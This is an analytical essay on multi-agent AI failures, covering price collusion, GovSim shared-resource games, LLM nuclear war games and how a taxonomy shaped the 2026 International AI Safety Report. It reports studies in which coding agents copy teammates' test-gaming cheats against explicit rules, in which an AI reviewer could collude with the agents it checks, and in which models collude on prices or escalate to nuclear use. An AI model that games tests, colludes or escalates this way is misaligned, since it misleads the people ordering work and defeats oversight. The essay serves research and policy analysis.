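These results may be weak evidence about deployed agents. Simulated markets have a handful of sellers, fixed costs and customers who follow a formula, and Fish and colleagues describe their own environment as simple. The models may also treat the exercise as a game. Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning raised the possibility that another agent might report it for collusion, but it went ahead because "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". This doesn't show whether it would do the same for a real shop. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) raises the same doubt about the newer model.

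The reply is right about rates, since an overcharge of 22 per cent between two copies of a DeepSeek model doesn't predict what airline passengers will pay. There is also very little direct evidence to compare that figure with. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, finds that most of what researchers know about how trading agents affect markets comes from simulations, and that few studies observe such agents together in a live market.

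But simplified markets can also understate the danger. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, while real agents may well have email. The survey describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

There is also evidence from a real market. Hammond and colleagues recount a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent after adoption. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such programs. If the software simply found better prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too, so the pattern fits collusion better. These older programs weren't language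 models, but sellers using language models would have the same incentives.

Similar data on language models may become available. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started to use generative AI for pricing. To repeat the petrol study, researchers would need to know when each seller adopted its software, but firms have a reason not to disclose this. One large law firm, Winston & Strawn, advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might read it as a signal to competitors.

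Asking agents whether they would collude is not a reliable test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel, it said no, although agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high in the experiment. Reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't enough either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* summarises an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still priced above the competitive level.

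### Copying an accepted cheat

It is harder to say whether agents that pick up bad behaviour from one another are colluding. In the largest experiment on this, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code to fit particular test cases, and Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it did either to pass the faulty test.

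He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which a program had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
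| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

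One reason to call this collusion is that it harms whoever ordered the code. They get a program fitted to a wrong answer, and the agents' shared record made that more likely. Hammond and colleagues count agents as colluding when they share a goal that people don't, and a team that passes round a way to fool the tests looks like an example. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* defines collusion as agents jointly getting around safety constraints, and that definition fits at least as well.

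But both definitions require the agents to act together, and the evidence that they did is weak. In a cartel, each firm benefits from the other's high price and would change its behavior if the other stopped charging it. When one agent copies another's cheating, though, the first cheater gains no score from it and has no way to punish a teammate who stays honest.

Vaid's comparisons suggest that the teammate matters less than the label and the method. Of 68 agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 cheated after reading one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. If the agents were conspiring, the recommendation should have made more difference. 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, so most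 did not need a partner.

The AI reviewer in these experiments came closest to a position where it could collude. It would clearly have been colluding if it had knowingly approved the other agents' cheats, but it rejected 171 of 172. Such collusion could defeat oversight wherever people rely on one AI system to check another.

Vaid calls what he found contagion, which is the better word. It resembles the spread of an error, except that every agent had the rule in its instructions and many broke it anyway. The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results can't show how often cheating would start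 to spread in ordinary use.

The distinction affects what an operator should do. A regulator can weaken a price cartel by making it easier for sellers to undercut each other unnoticed, which raises the discount factor they need to keep colluding. That would not help with a team of programming agents, for which Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests and ensuring that an honest agent's warning reaches the team before the system accepts the cheating submission. In the networks, where no submission carried a label, such warnings kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent.

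## Conflict and escalation between agents with different goals

Colluding agents gain at the expense of outsiders, whereas agents in conflict leave themselves worse off. The damage on the crowded bridge ended each day when the traffic cleared, but overusing a fish stock or a pasture does lasting damage because it leaves less for everyone later.

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so each can catch 10 tons every month, or 120 tons a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything again.

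Now suppose only one of them takes 20 tons. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80. To refill the lake within a month, the five must leave 50 tons, so they can catch only 6 tons each.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greedy fisher | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Each fisher if nobody is greedy | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The greedy fisher gains 6 tons, and the other four lose 16 tons between them. A fisher therefore gains by overfishing alone while the others help to repair the damage. If all five overfish, they lose almost a year's catch.

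### How language models managed a shared resource

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues used to test fifteen language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Their study is the shared-resource example in the 2026 edition's table of reliability issues.

Two further scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river they all pollute. Five agents running on the same model chose their amounts privately, then saw one another's choices and discussed them. The instructions explained the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed. The resource counted as surviving if it stayed at or above 5 per cent of its maximum for twelve months.

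Each model played every scenario five times, which makes 15 runs. The table omits the older Llama 2 models.

| Model | Runs in which the resource survived | Average survival in months | Average yield per agent, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
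| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Most of the bottom eight models used up the resource in the first month. Even a completely selfish agent should avoid that, because it gets 20 units when it could have had far more. Piatti and colleagues suggest that these models could not work out the long-term effects of their choices. When the researchers asked models to choose an amount alone, without discussion, no model made the sustainable choice more than 30 per cent of the time.

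The failures therefore come from both a real clash of incentives and poor planning. The stronger models did better in these runs, which complicates Hammond and colleagues' expectation that conflict may get worse as AI improves. But even an agent that plans perfectly faces the temptation in the fishing example, and these runs cannot show how often it would give in.

Talking helped the agents limit their use of the resource. When the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models, the agents tended to overuse the resource by 22 per cent. More than half of what agents said was negotiation, and only about 1 per cent fell into a category that covers excuses and punishment. The agents therefore relied much more on agreement than on the kind of threat that can hold a cartel together. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject.

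Adding a single sentence helped even more, lengthening average survival by four months. It told each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. This applies "universalization", the practice in moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many models could not reliably calculate, and that number may explain more of the improvement than the moral idea does.

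The researchers also ran a test in which four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable level of use before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a lot at first and cut back after the others talked to it. Of the tests, this one is closest to a market or a road, where agents can't choose who else uses it.

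GovSim is a case of conflict rather than miscoordination, because each agent's reward is its own harvest. Hammond and colleagues discuss it under social dilemmas.

These survival rates describe models from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-4o's 53 per cent is a poor guide to current agents. Studies of related dilemmas have found large differences between developers' models. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent.

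In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recalls a study he co-wrote of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this was disastrous for them. A group of agents' ability to preserve a resource may therefore depend on which companies' models are in it as well as on how capable they are. Work with GovSim has turned to institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the simulation and cites research from the same year on elected leaders and on reputation.

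### Escalation as a feedback loop

Hammond and colleagues observe that when one agent starts to overuse a resource, others often respond by taking more, and the conflict escalates. The same kind of feedback drove up two Amazon sellers' prices in 2011.

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed the prices of two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. The cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91 when he started. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

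0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 per cent a day, which doubles a price roughly every three days. The rule fits his records very well. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, it puts bordeebook's price two cycles later within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw.

The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Rising 27 per cent a day, a price of $134.97 would take about 51 days to return to the peak.

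Neither rule looks reckless. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath to cover the cost. The prices climbed because the two factors multiply to more than 1. Given profnath's rule, even a markup just above 0.17 per cent would have made prices climb, only more slowly. With a markup of 0.1 per cent, prices would have fallen by 0.07 per cent a day.

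Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would have revealed no problem, because the program would have changed its price once and stopped. A simple upper limit in either program would have stopped the prices from rising further. Unlike the high prices that colluding sellers charge, these could hardly have earned anyone a profit.

Speed makes such loops more dangerous. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, partly because of high-frequency trading programs. Later studies concluded that these programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a disturbance, but weaker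 evidence that they can start one.

Competition pushes traders towards programs that act faster than any supervisor can. If the two booksellers' programs had updated once a second instead of once a day, a price would have risen from $134.97 to more than $23 million in under a minute. In 2010 a temporary halt in trading gave people time to react. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other adaptive systems.

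### What the editions say about escalation

The multi-agent passages in section 2.2.1 of the 2026 edition do not mention escalation. The closest they come is a warning that errors can propagate and amplify, which doesn't describe the Amazon case, where both programs read each other's prices correctly. The section cites a paper on the flash crash, but only to support a remark that agents may work in settings such as financial services. It doesn't mention that automated traders helped deepen the crash.

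The International AI Safety Report leaves military uses to other bodies, which is a fair reason to omit war games and partly explains their absence. The first edition set military uses aside, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues list finance, energy management and scientific research as strategic or safety-critical settings for agents.

That reason does not extend to markets, or to cyberattacks, which the 2026 edition covers at length. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents for cyber offence and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks breach more systems, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than passive defence. These lessons reinforce each other, so the attacks could keep escalating and have consequences outside the network.

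The scenario is hypothetical, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely it is. But both agents would be doing what their owners asked, and no exchange could halt the contest the way it can halt trading. The Report could include a paragraph on this without going beyond its scope.

### Simulated crises, from 2024 to 2026

Most experiments on escalation between language models are war games. In an influential early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. In each game, all eight ran on the same model, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each day the agents could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model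 then summarised the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. Rivera and colleagues found that the nations tended to enter arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalating ones. It also reports that a 2025 study found similar results for 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5.

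The 2026 edition's writers could easily have found the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. It was published almost two years before the edition's cut-off, and Hammond and colleagues, whom the edition cites, describe it in a case study.

Payne published a test of newer models in the same month as the edition. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a risk of accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had chosen the action knew it was an accident.

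In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its choice as a limited strike on military targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne's figures also show some of this feedback, since opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. The outcome also depended heavily on which models were paired. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A developer who had tested only GPT-5.2 against itself would have got a reassuring result.

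*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found less escalation. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

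The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne's is a share of games rather than of individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, so each contained around 31 choices. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. The difference in counting could account for perhaps half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest must come from the rules, the scenarios, the models or the way each side reacted to the other.

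The benchmark cannot separate these causes because its questions include no second agent that responds to the model. It measures how a model tends to respond to a single situation, but escalation depends on a sequence of responses. The booksellers' programs would have seemed harmless in such a test.

### How far the results reflect the prompts

The results of a war game may mainly reflect what its designers wrote into it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts probably affected the agents' behaviour, and warn against treating the results as evidence of how such agents would act in general.

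The objection applies strongly to Payne's game. On each turn, the side that escalates further takes territory from the other, and a side that gains enough wins outright. The scoring gives the two sides almost no shared interest in restraint, although avoiding nuclear war is the main interest that real nuclear powers share. A model that makes concessions mostly loses. The descriptions of leaders and scenarios also encourage escalation, since one leader has a high tolerance for risk and some scenarios include a warning that the opportunity may not come again.

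Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently under the same descriptions. He argues that if Cold War cues had controlled them, they should all have managed the crisis carefully and stopped short of nuclear use. The differences show that the prompts didn't dictate each model's style. But all three played under the same rules, so the rules may still have had a substantial effect on how far they all escalated.

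One of his own findings supports the objection. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, but the same model looked cautious or aggressive depending on the scenario.

Other experiments changed the wording more directly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that, in a game about sovereignty over Greenland, framing the game around coercion raised the rate of escalating actions in all eight models, from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent overall. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins at once if it launches them. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but took part when the researchers presented it as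 a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from framing. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points, and significantly for only three of the eight models. The country's name had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. Models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question about escalation. All five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a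 model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Because of this sensitivity, none of these percentages can be used to estimate what a military adviser built on a language model would recommend. Comparisons with humans are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether officials would have threatened nuclear force less often.

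If wording can push a model towards escalation, careful wording and settings may also make escalation less likely. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two simple interventions in a 14-day war game with one small model that had no safety training.

But Rivera and colleagues expect that the operators of a real system would also prompt it with goals and a history of the dispute. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though an official under time pressure may still follow an agent's advice with little thought. A ministry can test its own agent with many descriptions of a crisis, but it cannot test its rival's agent this way and will probably never see that agent's instructions.

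## Whether cooperative AI researchers changed the framing

The 2026 edition takes its terms for failures between agents from cooperative AI researchers, probably mainly from work they had already published. Six of them also contributed to the edition as writers, advisers or reviewers, but the public record does not show whether their contributions changed the text. The edition classifies the risk differently from the way they had argued for.

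The claim that cooperative AI researchers changed the framing requires that the framing changed between editions and that the new wording follows the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. It also requires that Hammond and colleagues had a way to influence the text, and that other causes explain the change less well.

### What changed after the first edition

The wording changed most, from "complex new risks" in 2025 to miscoordination, conflict and collusion in 2026. The 2025 phrase comes from ten words in the executive summary and the 2026 terms from a full section, but that does not fully explain the difference. In the first edition's section on technical challenges for risk management, Bengio devotes four paragraphs to agents. He describes agents that delegate to other AI systems and warns of accidents, hijacking, malicious automation and loss of control. He does not mention failures between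 agents, although a reader would look there for the argument behind the summary's phrase.

The same chapter contains two ideas that would have suited risks from interacting agents. System safety engineering studies how the parts of a larger system interact, and allows for accidents with more complex causes than the failure of a component. "Safety of the intended function" covers systems that operate correctly but still pose a risk in unforeseen circumstances. This describes firm A's delivery agent quite well if its pilot succeeded only because firm B was still spreading its vans over the morning. The chapter applies both ideas to a single AI system and its surroundings. If the second edition had extended them to several agents, it could have described the jam on the bridge without calling it a reliability failure.

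The report also reclassified multi-agent risks, from a complication for people managing other risks to a type of malfunction. Hammond and colleagues had not argued for this. They consider multi-agent risks distinct from single-agent risks, and write that correlated failures among connected agents can lead to systemic risks, which do not fit the traditional division into misuse and accidents. In support, they cite work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, by Matthijs Maas, and by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Kasirzadeh later joined the 2026 edition's writing group, and Maas and Dafoe were informal reviewers. That edition has a category for systemic risks, but Bengio and colleagues put correlated failures under malfunctions.

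The report stopped mentioning interacting AI agents in its executive summary but added a line about them to the key information of one section. The framing changed, but only its wording clearly moved closer to the taxonomy.

### Traces of the taxonomy in the 2026 text

The new wording draws directly on the taxonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite the taxonomy for the sentence that names the three failures, use the same three terms in the same order, and also call them "failure modes". They cite it five times in section 2.2.1, more often than any other work.

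A smaller detail suggests that the 2026 edition drew closely on the paper by Hammond and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues predict that groups of agents will spread to energy management, and the 2026 edition also mentions agents in that field. Both cite a 2024 literature review by Camacho and colleagues about AI in the energy systems of smart cities. Few people writing about AI agents would be likely to find that review independently.

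The edition also pairs collusion with correlated failures in its remarks on evidence gaps. The pairing is slightly odd, because collusion is one of the taxonomy's failure modes, while correlated failure is an example within one of its risk factors. But Hammond and colleagues mention both in one sentence of their AI safety section, where they warn that agents given the same training might collude or fail in correlated ways. The edition cites only the taxonomy for the pairing.

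The remarks on liability are similar too. Both texts begin with the problem of deciding who is liable for harm caused by an AI agent, cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, and then say that the problem is harder when several agents are involved. This similarity is weaker evidence, since Kolt's paper is an obvious source on the law of AI agents and the order is natural.

Two of the six direct passages in section 2.2.1 appear to depend on the taxonomy, based on a rough check of which sources would remain without it. The remark about collusion and correlated failures would have no source. The sentence naming the three failures would rest only on the study of task records by Cemri and colleagues, whose categories include neither conflict between owners nor collusion in the taxonomy's sense. The warning that errors propagate and the definition of a multi-agent system would each still have five sources,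 including a textbook by Wooldridge for the definition.

The International AI Safety Report uses much less of the analysis. Section 2.2.1 covers error propagation and correlated failure, which the taxonomy classes as network effects. It does not discuss private information, commitment or selection pressures as causes of failure between agents, the factors that would help a policymaker understand why capable agents with different owners might still fail to reach an agreement.

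### Six authors on the contributor lists

Bengio and colleagues list six of the taxonomy's 44 authors as contributors to the 2026 edition. The middle column comes from Hammond and colleagues' statement of author roles.

| Person | Work on the taxonomy | Role in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis Hammond | Led and edited it, and led the section on collusion | Informal reviewer |
| Alan Chan | Led the section on governance and helped to organise and edit the whole | Informal reviewer |
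| Chandler Smith | Helped to edit it | Informal reviewer |
| Adam Gleave | Advised on the introduction and the section on AI safety | Informal reviewer |
| Vincent Conitzer | Advised on four sections, including the one on conflict | Senior Adviser |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Advised on every section | Member of the writing group |

Dafoe belongs with these six names if the claim is about cooperative AI in general. He was the first author of "Cooperative AI", a 2021 article in *Nature* that the edition cites in its definition of multi-agent systems. He did not co-write the taxonomy, but Hammond and colleagues thank him for helpful discussions.

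These roles offer very different opportunities to affect a text. Members of the writing group can draft sentences and choose references. Senior Advisers see the text later than outside specialists do, when large changes are probably harder to make. Kasirzadeh therefore had the best opportunity, although Hammond and colleagues list their paper's advisers last in order of contribution and state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

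Section 2.2.1 cites two other papers that Kasirzadeh co-wrote. One of them, on the hidden pitfalls of AI systems that do science, is cited in the same sentence as the energy review. This would make sense if Kasirzadeh drafted or revised that sentence, but another writer could easily have cited both papers.

Bengio and colleagues do not say who wrote which section. The episode description for The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) credits the section on technical safeguards to Stephen Casper, but there seems to be no similar statement about section 2.2.1.

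None of the 44 taxonomy authors appears in the first edition as a writer, Senior Adviser or panel member. The second edition lists 71 informal reviewers, but the first has only a short note of special thanks, so taxonomy authors might have commented on the 2025 text without being named. The four reviewers in the table therefore cannot count as a change. Across the roles that both editions list, the number of taxonomy authors rose from zero to two, Conitzer and Kasirzadeh.

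The lists from late 2025 give little evidence of when Conitzer and Kasirzadeh joined. Bengio and colleagues name 23 Senior Advisers in the First Key Update of October. All of them reappear in February 2026, and Conitzer is the only addition. Kasirzadeh is also missing from the October list, but so are 16 other writers of the second edition, presumably because a short update needed a smaller team.

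Being listed as an informal reviewer also may not mean that someone commented on the section about agents. The First Key Update thanks five people for comments, and the Second thanks three more. None of the eight co-wrote the taxonomy, and all eight are among the 71 reviewers of the 2026 edition. The later list may therefore include people who commented only on a Key Update or on another section. Chan, for example, also works on identifiers and other infrastructure for agents, and could just as well have reviewed the section on safeguards.

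The causation might run the other way. Once the writers had decided to cover interacting agents, they had good reason to ask the researchers who wrote the best-known taxonomy to check the text. They seem to have done something similar for other subjects. The section on biological risks cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work, and three of the people who wrote it (Jasper Götting, Dan Hendrycks and Seth Donoughe) are among the informal reviewers. That is not a reason to think virologists changed how the Report classifies biological weapons, and the overlap with the taxonomy could be equally routine.

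### Multi-agent expertise that was already there

Several people with relevant expertise contributed to both editions. Nick Jennings and Gopal Ramchurn, who co-wrote a 2004 review of trust in multi-agent systems, were Senior Advisers for both. Bernhard Schölkopf, who co-wrote *Cooperate or Collapse*, the shared-resource study in the 2026 edition's table of reliability issues, was also a Senior Adviser for both. The Gradient Institute reviewed both editions, and the Australian government names it as a contributor on its page about the 2026 report.

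Jennings, Ramchurn and Schölkopf all advised on the first edition, but its executive summary had only ten words on harm between interacting agents. This is evidence against the simple theory that a text covers a subject because specialists were involved. If three specialists made so little difference in 2025, the involvement of Hammond and Conitzer in 2026 is not strong evidence that they made a large one.

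The treatment of Jennings and Ramchurn's own work supports this. The 2026 edition cites their review as an example of older research, then says it is unclear whether such research applies to modern agents. Advising on the Report evidently did not guarantee specialists a favourable assessment of their work.

But their presence in both editions also helps narrow down the possible causes. The writers already had access to general multi-agent expertise in 2024, so that expertise cannot by itself explain why the wording changed. The cause must involve something new in 2025. Both the taxonomy and the listed involvement of its authors were new that year.

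The Gradient Institute's guide by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2025, was also new. Bengio and colleagues cite only this guide for the warning that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together. The Institute also had a place among the reviewers, so it has the same two connections to the edition as the researchers who wrote the taxonomy. If those connections are enough to show that cooperative AI researchers influenced the text, they also show that the Gradient Institute did.

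### Agents on sale, new writers and a late publication date

The most obvious rival explanation is that agents became more common. Bengio had already described heavy investment in agents in the first edition, but companies released many more of them in 2025. Google announced its Agent2Agent and Agent Payments protocols that year. Bengio and colleagues report that commercial and research interest in agents had greatly increased. Bengio also publicly linked new safety challenges to "advances in agency of the AI systems", according to Digital Watch's summary of a summit session, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*.

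The growth of the industry explains much of the new subsection. Its main example, a team of agents that reviews research literature, comes from Anthropic's 2025 description of its own research product. A writer who had followed only the industry would probably have described such a team and warned that mistakes can spread through it. That writer would have had much less reason to mention collusion, because none of the agents in such a team belongs to a competitor, and the edition reports little evidence of collusion anywhere. Industry growth can explain why the edition added a subsection on multi-agent systems, but not why it used these three terms.

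The team of writers also changed. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera led the first edition and advised on planning the second, while Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers. Of the 33 people who wrote the second edition under Bengio, 20 had not been on the first edition's writing team. The framing may have changed simply because the new writers had different interests.

Clare and Prunkl were already lead writers in October 2025, when the First Key Update treated coordination between agents as a capability and mentioned no harm from it, so changing the lead writers was not enough to get such harms covered. This is only a partial test of the explanation, because the Key Updates covered selected developments and had no section on reliability where those harms could have been discussed.

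The second edition's narrower scope made agents more central to the text, which may also have helped change the framing. But neither the narrower scope nor the growth of the industry explains the vocabulary.

The remaining explanation is timing. The first edition's writers could not have cited a taxonomy that appeared eleven weeks after they had finished.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Preliminary discussions about the taxonomy with members of the UK's AI Safety Taskforce; early versions presented at talks and workshops |
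| 5 December 2024 | End of writing for the first edition |
| 19 February 2025 | Publication of the taxonomy |
| February to July 2025 | Planning phase for the second edition |
| October and November 2025 | Key Updates, with no taxonomy author among the people thanked for comments |
| 3 February 2026 | Publication of the second edition, with six taxonomy authors among its contributors |

Timing explains very well why the three terms were absent in 2025, but this explanation is compatible with the claim that cooperative AI researchers changed the framing. If the terms appeared in the Report because the taxonomy had become available to cite, then the researchers who wrote the taxonomy changed the Report's wording by publishing it.

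The ideas were circulating before the paper came out, though. Hammond and colleagues presented earlier versions at several venues, including a workshop on multi-agent security at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. They had also discussed the project with the UK taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, which now provides part of the Report's Secretariat. So the first edition's organisers could have heard of this research well before that edition's cut-off. The ten words in the 2025 executive summary might come from such a conversation, but nothing in the record connects them. The three terms did not appear in the first edition despite this early contact. The writing team has to synthesise literature, so a paper it can cite is probably much more useful than a discussion with someone who is writing one.

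Seven of the other twelve works cited in the multi-agent subsection also date from 2025, so even without the taxonomy, the writers would have had new material, mostly on how errors and messages spread through groups of language models. They would probably still have written the subsection, but with less on conflict and collusion.

### Influence through publication and through review

The taxonomy could have influenced the report through publication if a writer simply read it and found it useful. Influence through review requires more, because a taxonomy author must have suggested an addition or rewording that the writers accepted and would not have made on their own. Most of the evidence fits both routes, so it cannot distinguish between them.

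Suppose, using invented figures, that writers who had read the taxonomy would use its three terms 80 per cent of the time without advice from its authors and 90 per cent of the time with advice. Someone who initially thought influence through reading alone and influence through review equally likely should, after finding the terms in the text, raise the probability of influence through review only from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

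Better evidence would be an addition or correction that a taxonomy author would be much more likely than an ordinary reader to make. Several such corrections are missing from section 2.2.1. Hammond led the taxonomy's section on collusion, yet the edition gives no example of collusion. Conitzer advised on the section on conflict, yet the edition's table files a social dilemma under "miscoordination and conflict" without separating the two. The edition also says that evidence on collusion is limited but does not mention the pricing experiments that the taxonomy cites. If taxonomy authors reviewed this section closely, either they let these points pass or the edition's writers did not act on their comments. They may also have read other sections instead.

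That is mild evidence against strong influence through review. It is weaker evidence against influence from Kasirzadeh, who could have contributed the references and the three terms as a writer working under a tight length limit. A subsection this short has no room for much of the taxonomy.

Public statements do not show whether cooperative AI researchers changed the framing of the International AI Safety Report. When the Cooperative AI Foundation launched the taxonomy, it said it hoped to give policymakers a basis for dealing with multi-agent risks, but did not mention the Report. The Foundation does publicise other policy work. *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) describes the Foundation's part in an event run by The Future Society, a non-profit that reviewed both editions of the Report. This account appeared on 9 December 2025, after the period that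 the second edition covers, so the event probably had little effect on the text.

In 2026 the Foundation also held a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and wrote a policy memo about it. The announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, refers to "system-level risks" that current governance and risk management frameworks cannot handle. That is still quite different from calling them reliability challenges, which suggests that the Report had not adopted the category its possible advisers would have preferred.

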